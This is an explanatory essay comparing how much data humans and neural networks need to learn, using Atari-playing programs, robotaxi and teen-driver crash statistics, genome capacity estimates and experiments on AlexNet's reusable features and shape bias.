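### Whether imagined games count

The Atari 100k benchmark counts only moves in the real game, and by that measure EfficientZero V2 needed no more practice than the human tester. Knoche uses the same measure and sees such programs as evidence that known methods can close much of the gap in data efficiency between neural networks and humans.

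Byrnes disagrees. He accepts counting only real moves, not simulated ones, when the practical problem is a shortage of data, but thinks it largely beside the point in a comparison with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which by his figure trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if someone showed that it needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, Byrnes says he would still consider the 40 million a very important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

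Measuring learning speed in days favours the machine, because the time depends on how fast the computers run as well as on how much the program learns from each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that AlphaZero learns much faster than human champions, because it surpasses them in days while they train for years.

People also rehearse, as when a chess player works through a sequence of moves in her head. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* suggests that the brain may also train itself offline, in "dreaming or quiet wakefulness". Byrnes points out that someone lost in thought takes in very little, so rehearsal replaces experience instead of adding to it. One commenter wondered whether most human simulation might be unconscious and far faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible.

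Some evidence for fast replay comes from animals. In 2002, Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson found that cells in a rat's hippocampus fired in the same order during sleep as they had when the rat ran along a track, but about 20 times faster. Each burst lasted about a tenth of a second, so the finding doesn't show how much practice a night's sleep provides. Sleep also can't explain how the people Tsividis and colleagues observed learned a new game within minutes. Any rehearsal that helped those players must have happened while they were playing.

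EfficientZero V2 predicts far more possible future states than a person could consciously imagine. In robot-style control tasks, it predicts 32 states per decision. If its Atari searches are the same size, the 100,000 moves it makes in two hours of real play involve 3.2 million predicted states, equivalent to about 59 hours of play, not counting the searches it repeats on old moves. Real moves are the right measure of how much contact with the world a learner needs. A comparison of how the program and a person learn should also include the predicted states, as well as the person's mental rehearsal if anyone could measure it.

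### Curiosity and other inborn rewards

Imagined practice helps little if the program has never found anything worth practising. In Private Eye, random play almost never earns points, so a world model can learn little about reward from the stored moves. A person may find it rewarding to enter a new room even if it earns no points.

Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed in 2016 that the brain has many built-in objectives, which vary between regions and change as a person grows up. If so, people may learn a game quickly partly because they get useful feedback long before the score changes. Inborn rewards differ from prior beliefs about keys and ladders because they can make a learner seek out what it doesn't yet know.

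Rewarding curiosity helps programs learn some games that they otherwise fail to learn. In the small game used by Dubey and colleagues, a standard program came nowhere near a solution in 10 million steps, while one that earned an extra reward whenever its predictions were wrong solved the game in 4 million. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020), which gets an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the larger Atari set. But it needed up to 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play.

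A crude reward for change can also mislead, because a countdown timer changes whatever the player does. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built a program called Wayfarer that concentrates on what its own actions affect. It learns features that vary slowly during play, as the character's whereabouts might, and practises skills that push each feature up or down. For a feature u, the reward for the upward skill is

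$$r = u(x_{t+n}) - u(x_t)$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the screen now and x<sub>t+n</sub> the screen n steps later. The downward skill gets the opposite reward. Wayfarer made its largest gains in games that need long exploration, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, but it trained on 200 million frames, as much as DQN and 500 times the two-hour budget.

These rewards have let programs learn harder games but have not brought them near human data efficiency. People's curiosity may work better because their priors direct it. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players headed for anything that stood out from the background, and they explored almost at random when all the visual cues were gone. EMPA similarly directs its exploration towards kinds of object it has not yet touched. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this with random exploration, EMPA failed about as often as DDQN,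 even though it kept all its assumptions about how games work.

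## Learning to drive

Driving is perhaps the best-known example of the gap in data efficiency between people and neural networks. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, and Knoche compares "a few dozen hours" with the billions of miles driven by self-driving cars. But those hours are roughly what a teenager needs to get a licence, while companies have driven the miles in pursuit of a much lower crash rate.

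### What a new driver can do

Learners in North America usually have about 6 hours of professional lessons, according to *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016). That is about how long it takes to learn to steer, brake and stay in lane. The usual US recommendation adds 50 hours of practice with a parent or other supervisor, while Queensland requires 100 hours and Victoria 120. So 20 to 30 hours is on the low side even for getting a licence.

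New drivers keep improving for years, fastest in the first six months and the first thousand miles. Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2014), in *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey*, followed 410,230 people who got a licence between the ages of 17 and 20. Among those licensed within a month of turning 17, police recorded 256 crashes per 10,000 drivers in the first month, 170 in the sixth, 139 in the twelfth and 86 in the twenty-fourth.

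Some of that fall may not be due to learning. The records don't reliably show who had left the state, as many 18-year-olds do for college, and teenagers also mature as they get older. But Curry and colleagues also compared drivers of the same age. Among drivers who had just turned 18, those with a year's experience had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers, compared with 212 for those in their first month.

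The kinds of crash that became less common also suggest learning. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* (2011) found that North Carolina teenagers' crashes while turning left, pulling out of a driveway or running off the road fell especially fast. This surprised the researchers, because these teenagers had already spent a year driving under supervision.

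Learner drivers evidently rely partly on their supervisor's skill. MedlinePlus Magazine's *Keeping teens safe behind the wheel* describes a study of 90 teenagers who were eight times more likely to have a crash or near-crash in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months on a learner's permit.

Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers*, used cameras and sensors in people's own cars to record crashes, including minor bumps. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 0.95 crashes per 10,000 miles, compared with 0.17 for those aged 35 to 55. The teenagers' rate did not fall significantly over two years, but the study could easily have missed an improvement. The teenagers already had an average of 1.3 years' experience, including supervised practice, when they joined, and only 31 of the 254 were still providing data at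 the end.

New drivers are still good at avoiding serious crashes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) reports 361 injury crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers aged 16 and 17, or one every 277,000 miles. Teenagers in the sensor study each drove about 1,600 miles in their first three months of taking part. At that pace, a driver who never improved would average more than 40 years between injury crashes.

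### How safe the robotaxis are

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The company's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so its cars had 82 per cent fewer. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

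These are the company's own calculations, but it publishes the data behind them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found an advantage for the cars, though a smaller one. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles up to 2024. The robotaxis did worse than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin.

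Waymo's benchmark covers drivers of all ages, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with new drivers. Nationally, drivers aged 16 and 17 have about 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. If the same ratio held on the streets where Waymo operates, the rates there would be roughly as follows.

| Driver | Injury crashes per million miles, US, 2014–15 | Estimate for Waymo's streets |
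|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–17 | 3.61 | 13.0 |
| Aged 18–19 | 1.97 | 7.1 |
| Aged 30–59 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| Aged 60–69 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| All ages | 1.05 | 3.77 (Waymo's benchmark) |
| Waymo's cars | | 0.67 (measured) |

The national rate for people in their sixties happens to equal Waymo's, but the two are not comparable. The national figures include freeways and quiet country roads but omit crashes not reported to the police. Waymo's benchmark covers busy city streets and adds an allowance for unreported crashes.

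On this estimate, a newly licensed 16-year-old has about 19 times as many injury crashes per mile as a robotaxi, and even the safest age group has 3.6 times as many. If drivers must be as safe as Waymo, most people never reach that level however long they practise, so no ratio can be calculated.

Crash rates are also an imperfect measure of learning. The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and some of Waymo's advantage must come from avoiding these problems. Waymo's record also reflects more than the performance of a trained network. In a 2026 statement, the company describes a separate safety system in the car that monitors every path the driving software proposes.

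The task also differs, because a teenager's licence covers unfamiliar roads, snow and freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's safety data drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and none of the five cities in the data gets much snow. The 82 per cent figure excludes freeways.

Waymo's driverless cars have recently done badly on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways, as ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction. The company said the recent incidents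 caused no collisions or injuries. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

A teenager knows what road workers and a police blockade mean before the first driving lesson. But people also drive into construction zones, and without rates for both people and self-driving cars, it's impossible to say which do so more often. The incidents do show that a self-driving car can be far safer than people on average and still fail in situations most people would find easy.

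### How many hours each learner has had

Waymo has published the size of one training set, which covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by its human safety drivers (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The average speed is 12.5 miles an hour, which is typical of city traffic. At that speed, Waymo's driverless miles come to about 22 million hours. According to Knoche, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles while supervising its self-driving software, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour.

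Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours by age 16. The table compares the cars' hours with that figure and with 50 hours of practice.

| Driving | Hours | Divided by 50 hours' practice | Divided by 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data in Waymo's study | 447,000 | 8,900 | 5 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 22 million | 430,000 | 230 |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 330 million | 6.7 million | 3,600 |

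Patel says that even with those 16 years included, a teenager has had at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. The Tesla row fits that claim, but it counts the miles customers have driven, which accumulate whether or not the software needs them. The first row counts data actually used in training, and its ratio is only about five.

The first row also makes the cars look more data-efficient than they are, because the models in the study did not learn to see. Separate software had already turned the sensor data into the positions and speeds of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. The models learned to predict how up to eight road users, including the car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds. Waymo's full system has learned from much more than these 447,000 hours, including what Waymo (2026) describes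 as billions of miles in simulation.

Even within the study, the amount of data depends on whether one counts the original recordings or the examples cut from them. Baniodeh and colleagues cut the recordings into 541 million 16-second examples. Because the examples overlap, they total 2.4 million hours, over five times the length of the recordings.

A fair comparison requires knowing how much data a car would need to learn to drive as well as a newly licensed 17-year-old, and none of these figures provides that. The study found that the models' errors fell steadily and their driving in simulation improved as computing, model size and data grew together, but it did not relate the amount of data to the crash rate on the road.

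### Sixteen years before the first lesson

Whether those 93,000 hours belong in the count depends on what the teenager can already do when starting to learn to drive. By 16, a person can judge how fast a car is approaching, guess that a child may run after a ball, and steer a bicycle. Knoche therefore calls the 30 hours fine-tuning, after roughly two decades of pretraining.

Byrnes argues that even a fair version of the comparison would favour people. He imagines giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and Minecraft, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no known program would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

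Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so the argument rests on companies not having used the approach. That is decent evidence when so much money is at stake, but a company might also avoid the approach because it would need too much computing power or produce a program too large to run in a car.

Waymo has tried a partial version of this. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to train part of its driving system, so that it could draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world in rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, that part can signal the car to take another route. So a robotaxi no longer starts from nothing either, though what it gets from Gemini comes from text, pictures and video, not from moving around in the world. Broad pretraining has not reduced Waymo's driving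 data to anywhere near 30 hours, which fits Byrnes's view. But Waymo is trying to build the safest car it can, so it has no reason to find out how little driving data would be enough.

Knoche replies that the car's computer limits the size of the model. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while a server for a leading language model has about 1,100 gigabytes. If larger models need less data, a company that must fit its model into a car has to make up for the model's small size with more miles of driving data.

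This explains less than Knoche suggests, because a car can run a smaller model than the one that learned to drive. Waymo trains large "teacher" models in data centres and distils them into smaller "student" models for its cars. If size were the main obstacle, a teacher could learn from a few dozen hours of driving and then be distilled into a student. Distillation would lose some skill, though Kim and colleagues kept most of the benefit when they distilled their ensemble of language models.

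Waymo's own study is also evidence against size being the bottleneck. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need extra data to cover uncommon situations. They conclude that cars can benefit directly from more training, because the best models are small enough to run in them. However, this size is best when computing is scarce, and a developer with plenty of computing but few recordings would probably want a larger model.

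Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, the game-playing program that practises in a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. The program would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,500 hours, which is 350 times the recommended practice but less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life. Since the program would have no earlier experience, Knoche's guess implies that it would need far more driving than a teenager but less experience in total.

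Knoche thinks the ideas still missing are mainly about how to train world models whose knowledge carries over to new situations. Byrnes doesn't think the experiment would succeed with known methods even with a bigger computer, in the car or elsewhere.

### What a genome can hold

A teenager learning to drive has sixteen years of experience and was born with a brain that evolution had shaped. Some people regard evolution as our pretraining. Knoche describes each animal's life as one trial in an enormous search for bodies and brains that reproduce successfully. That search took hundreds of millions of years, but a child inherits only what fits in the genome.

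The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

$$3\times10^{9}\times 2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 750\ \text{megabytes}$$

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes comes from storing each letter of the genome as a full byte. Two bits per letter are enough, which reduces the total to about 750 megabytes. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the 750-megabyte genome. At four bits per parameter, the ratio would still be more than 3,000.

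The 750 megabytes are an upper limit, since much of the genome is repetitive and it has to specify a liver and a skeleton as well as a brain. Patel points out that only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, which would be 7.5 to 15 megabytes. Counting only that part is too strict, because other DNA controls where and when genes are active, which matters a great deal for how a brain grows.

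A full list of the brain's connections would not fit either, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019. Picking out one of roughly 100 billion nerve cells takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 100 trillion connections leads would need

$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Zador argued that brains do not start out blank, since spiders hunt from birth and a foal walks within hours, which leaves little time for learning. In his view, genomes contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule such as "connect each cell of this type to its nearest neighbours of that type" is short however many cells there are. Zador called the genome's limited capacity to pass wiring information between generations the genomic bottleneck, and suggested that it favours simple wiring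 that works in many situations over wiring that suits only one.

Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in 2024. They gave every unit in a network a short binary label. A second, much smaller network represented the genome. Given the labels of two units, it output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole large network from far fewer numbers. The researchers trained the small network so that the large one would do its task well without any training of its own.

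This method compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the networks it generated sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On the harder tasks, they were also better starting points for learning something new. A file far smaller than a network's parameters can therefore pass on a good deal of ability, so Patel's comparison of sizes does not rule out that much ability is inherited.

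But the researchers had optimised the small network for its task, whereas evolution could not have optimised us for driving, because cars are less than 150 years old. Anything we inherit that helps us drive must have evolved for something else, such as judging distance or noticing that an object is getting closer.

Patel's view is that evolution supplied settings and goals and left knowledge to be learned. This seems too strong for animals in general, since a foal that walks on its first day has inherited more than a way of learning to walk. It's more plausible for people, who take about a year to walk and many more to be ready to drive.

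Inborn goals would help a learner driver. A teenager doesn't need to crash to learn that crashing is bad, because she has already learned from fear and pain to avoid hitting things, whereas engineers have to build that preference into a car or supply examples of it. Knoche thinks inborn goals probably explain part of people's data efficiency, though he reports that Byrnes doubts they explain much of it.

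## AlexNet and the claim that it does a single task

A teenager learning to drive can reuse what sixteen years of other activities have taught her. AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, seems to be the opposite kind of learner, since all it does is name what is in a photograph. But calling it "single-task" can mean at least four things:

1. Its makers trained it on one objective.
2. The finished network gives one kind of answer.
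3. What its inner layers have learned is useful only for that task.
4. It cannot learn a second task without losing the first.

The first two statements are true, but experiments with AlexNet and closely related networks show that the other two do not follow from them.

### How AlexNet works

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet on photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million web images that paid workers had labelled. An annual competition used 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training. Many categories are narrow, and over a hundred are breeds of dog.

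A photograph enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and passes through eight layers. The first five are convolutional: each slides small filters across its input and records how well every spot matches each filter. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, which after training respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. The next four layers have 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, which respond to combinations of what the previous layer found. The last three layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, and each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before.

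Each filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so the 96 filters of the first layer need only about 35,000 parameters. Most of the network's 60 million parameters are in the first of its three fully connected layers.

The final layer produces one score z for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

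With only three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's only training objective is to raise the probability of the correct label. The probabilities always add up to 1, even for a photograph of something outside the 1,000 categories. AlexNet has no output for where objects are, how many there are or how far away they are.

A label chosen from 1,000 options carries about 10 bits, so the 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters. To limit overfitting, Krizhevsky and his co-authors added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step. Training took about 90 passes through the photographs and five to six days on two graphics cards.

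The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the network's five most probable. AlexNet's error was 18.2 per cent. The better-known figure of 15.3 per cent is that of the winning entry, which averaged seven networks, two of them first trained on all 15 million photographs. The runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers, had an error of 26.2 per cent.

### What else its features are good for

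Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton already had a hint that the inner layers had learned something more general. They compared photographs by the 4,096 numbers each one produced in the last layer before the output. Photographs with similar numbers tended to show the same kind of thing, even when the dogs or elephants in them stood in different poses and the pixels had little in common. So a network trained only to label pictures could also be used to find similar ones.

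Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested this idea on new tasks. They trained their own copy of AlexNet, froze its parameters and discarded the last layer. The network then converted each new picture into 4,096 numbers, called features, and a simple classifier learned to sort pictures by these features alone. With one labelled example of each of about a hundred kinds of object, the classifier got 33 per cent of new pictures right. In another test, it learned office objects from Amazon's product photographs and got 54 per cent right when tested on webcam images. The same kind of classifier got 11 per cent right using an older, hand-designed set of features.

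In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) did the same with OverFeat, a network built like AlexNet and trained on the same kind of data. The table compares both groups' results with those of the best earlier methods that did not use a network's features.

| Task | Who tested it | Reused features, % correct | Best earlier method, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 kinds of object | Donahue and colleagues | 86.9 | 84.3 |
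| 397 kinds of scene | Donahue and colleagues | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | Razavian and colleagues | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| 200 species of bird | Razavian and colleagues | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | Razavian and colleagues | 86.8 | 80.7 |

The last three wins depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures, without which the reused features scored below the earlier methods. Still, those methods were elaborate systems that specialists had tuned for each task, while the features came from a network trained for something else. The scene results are the most telling, because learning to name objects does not obviously require learning what distinguishes an abbey from a diner.

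Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how reusable each layer is. They split ImageNet's categories at random into two sets of 500 and trained a network much like AlexNet on the first set. They then copied its early layers into a new network, froze them and trained the remaining layers on the second set. A network trained only on the second set got 62.5 per cent of pictures right. Copying the first two layers left accuracy almost unchanged, while copying all seven layers before the output lowered it by 8 percentage points. When one set contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones, the drop grew to 25 points.

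Overly specialised features caused only part of that loss. Accuracy also fell when Yosinski and colleagues froze the first four or five layers of a network and retrained the rest on the *same* task. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and retraining the upper layers alone did not restore the fit between them. Specialisation was the main cause of the loss only in the sixth and seventh layers.

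When the copied layers continued to train, the new network scored 1.6 points higher on average than one trained on the second set alone. So earlier training on other categories helped slightly, even with about 645,000 pictures of the new ones.

Some of the features' value may come from the network's design rather than its training. Donahue and colleagues found that features from an untrained network did about as well as hand-designed ones at recognising the 101 kinds of object. On the larger ImageNet task, however, Yosinski and colleagues found that accuracy dropped almost to chance when the first three layers kept their random parameters. AlexNet's features are therefore useful well beyond its original task, mainly because of what the network learned, but they become less useful as the new task differs more from the original.

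### Learning a second task without forgetting the first

Letting the copied layers keep learning can make the network worse at the old task, because that task depends on the parameters that change. For example, fully training the one-parameter toy network to turn 2 into 6 brings w to 3. If it is then trained to turn 5 into 10, w moves to 2, and the network turns 2 into 4 instead of 6.

No single value of w suits both tasks. A network with 60 million parameters probably has settings that suit two tasks, but gradient descent reduces only the error on the examples it is given. If those all come from the second task, nothing counteracts changes that ruin performance on the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, in a small network that learned to add 1 to other numbers and lost the ability while learning to add 2. It also happened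 to the network that Russin and colleagues trained on one group of items and then another.

Retraining only the last layer avoids the problem. If h(x) stands for the 4,096 features of a picture x, the network can have two last layers with separate parameters:

$$\text{old answer} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{old}}\,h(x)), \qquad \text{new answer} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{new}}\,h(x))$$

Training on the new task changes only W<sub>new</sub>, so every old answer stays the same. For the 397 kinds of scene, W<sub>new</sub> has about 1.6 million parameters, less than 3 per cent of AlexNet's size.

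AlexNet can therefore learn a second task without losing the first, but only if an engineer arranges it. One way is to freeze the shared layers, but they then stop improving, which is a handicap if the new task is very different. Another is to mix old examples into the new training, if the developer still has them. People forget things too, but someone who learns to drive doesn't lose the ability to ride a bicycle, and nobody has to intervene to preserve it.

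### Recognising distorted pictures

Even at naming objects, networks like AlexNet work differently from people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in twelve ways and showed them to people and to three of AlexNet's successors. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the viewer chose from 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "car". The networks matched people for minor changes of colour, but people did better with all the other changes, such as blur, rotation and noise. With strong noise, one of the networks answered "bottle" to almost everything.

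Training a network on distorted pictures helped it only with the same distortion. A network trained on pictures with random black and white dots could beat people on such pictures, but it did no better than guessing when the noise changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, and the people tested had never practised on most of these distortions.

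Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults to check whether people cope better than networks with distorted pictures simply because they have seen so much more. The youngest children knew fewer of the objects, and recognised only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, compared with 97 per cent for adults. But distortion lowered their scores by nearly the same proportion as it lowered adults' scores. Four- to six-year-olds did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs.

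By 2022, networks trained on much larger collections had caught up with people on these tests. Huber and colleagues compared how many pictures people and networks had seen, counting every human fixation, or pause of the eyes, as a new picture. By that generous count, 13- to 15-year-olds had seen 779 million pictures, while the network that matched them had processed 7.2 billion. Counting only one new picture a minute would reduce the teenagers' total to about 4 million.

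The gap is sometimes narrower. One network trained on 14 million different pictures was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, who by one mid-range estimate has seen a similar number of images. This comparison leaves out the network's repeated passes through its pictures but includes a child's repeated views of the same toy.

People and networks with equal scores also made different mistakes. Huber and colleagues measured how much two viewers' errors fell on the same distorted pictures, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.36 between people of different ages, but only 0.13 between people and networks.

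### Texture and shape

Part of the difference seems to be that people and networks rely on different features of an object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, AlexNet 42.9 per cent and its successor ResNet-50 22.1 per cent.

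A network can do well on ImageNet without learning overall shape. One network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the correct label among its top five 70 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the correct label. The patch network's score fell to 10 per cent. ResNet-50, trained from scratch on the repainted photographs, classified images by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time and was also more robust to most distortions. Its design had not changed, so the standard version's preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

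A child's early eyesight may serve a similar purpose. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures, then gradually improved them following measurements of how human sight develops from birth to age 25.

| Viewer | Chose shape over texture, % |
|---|---|
| Adults | 96 |
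| Children aged 4 to 6 | 88 |
| AlexNet | 43 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 22 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81 |
| ResNet-50, a different set of ordinary photographs | 34 |
| ResNet-50, the same set with child-like development | 90 |

The version in the last row lost some accuracy in gaining its preference for shape. A milder version chose shape 70 per cent of the time and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65 per cent compared with 63). The gradual increase in contrast mattered most, and the effect was weaker when Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development. The training used 1.5 million photographs, so at least one human-like trait depends more on the order and quality of the data than on the amount.

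But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the cat-and-elephant test because the texture also fills the background, which makes it the stronger signal for a network. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background, since removing the texture there made the same networks look more shape-based. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that people often disagree about what the textures are. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it measured 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape.

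Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. An older-style ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76. The network therefore seems to depend more on small local shapes than on texture. This revises the explanation, but the network still uses much less of the information left after shuffling than people do.

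The same design kept 62 per cent with modern training methods, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65. Models trained on pictures together with language matched people most closely. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise found that standard vision networks still rely mostly on texture, and that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape.

Large general-purpose models had not closed the gap by 2025. Lu and colleagues tested whether several could find simple shapes formed by the arrangement of a scene, which people see easily. GPT-4o found 15 per cent of the shapes, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 12 per cent, while a small network whose training imitated child development found 36 per cent. Developers have since replaced all three large models, so these scores do not measure the performance of the leading models of late 2026.

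### What animals use sight for

Recognising objects is only part of what an animal does with its eyes. A cat hunting a mouse also has to keep looking at it, judge how far away it is and time a jump to where it will be. AlexNet's training worked against some of these abilities. Its makers gave shifted and mirrored copies of a photograph the same label as the original, which rewarded the network for giving the same answer wherever an object was in the picture and whichever way it faced.

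In people, recognition and the guidance of movement depend on partly separate brain pathways. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a woman with brain damage who could not report the angle of a slot but turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through. Researchers usually compare networks like AlexNet to the pathway for recognising objects. Attention involves other parts of the brain, including a midbrain region that helps turn the eyes towards sudden movement. AlexNet receives one complete picture and processes all of it in a single pass, so it does not select where to look.

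So AlexNet is at best a counterpart to one part of an animal's visual system, and it would be odd to treat its accuracy on ImageNet as a measure of how well it sees in general. Neural networks can judge depth, but even recent general-purpose ones have trouble with some forms of it. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text could judge the slant of a surface from its texture alone. People can do this, though with systematic errors, but the models failed. The vision components of four models did contain information about the slant, so the models seem to have trouble putting it into words.

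### One network for many tasks

For several years after 2012, developers usually built a separate network for each task, often starting from one trained on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned to match pictures with captions, which removed the need for a fixed list of categories. A user could type in any set of labels, and the network would pick the one that fitted a picture best.

A year later, Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same 1.2 billion parameters. Reed and colleagues converted screens, words and the arm's movements into tokens, and trained the network to predict the next token in recordings of the tasks. They mixed the tasks together during training, so if a change made the network worse at one task, training could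 correct it. This avoids catastrophic forgetting without freezing any parameters, but all the tasks have to be available from the start. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks.

General-purpose models have since become ordinary products. A user can show one a photograph, ask how many people are in it and whether a ladder in it looks safe, and then have the same model write a computer program. Such models still play most Atari games worse than programs built for a single game, but that doesn't mean a network can do only one task.

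Most of these models still learn mainly by predicting the next token yet can do many tasks, so AlexNet was limited to one task by its output rather than by its single training objective. It could only choose among 1,000 labels, which answers one question about a picture, whereas text can answer almost any. "Single-task" was a fair description of AlexNet as released, but it was never true of its features and is no longer true of neural networks in general. However, a model's ability to do many tasks does not by itself show that learning one helps with another, because its developer may have trained it on all of them.

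## Carrying a skill from one field to another

A model can do many tasks without any of them having made the others easier to learn. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's makers, thinks current models are poor at carrying over what they learn. Patel's interview with him, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, came out on 25 November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. In it, Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guessed that the 100-hour student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the 10,000-hour student but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition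 problem they can find and then generate more.

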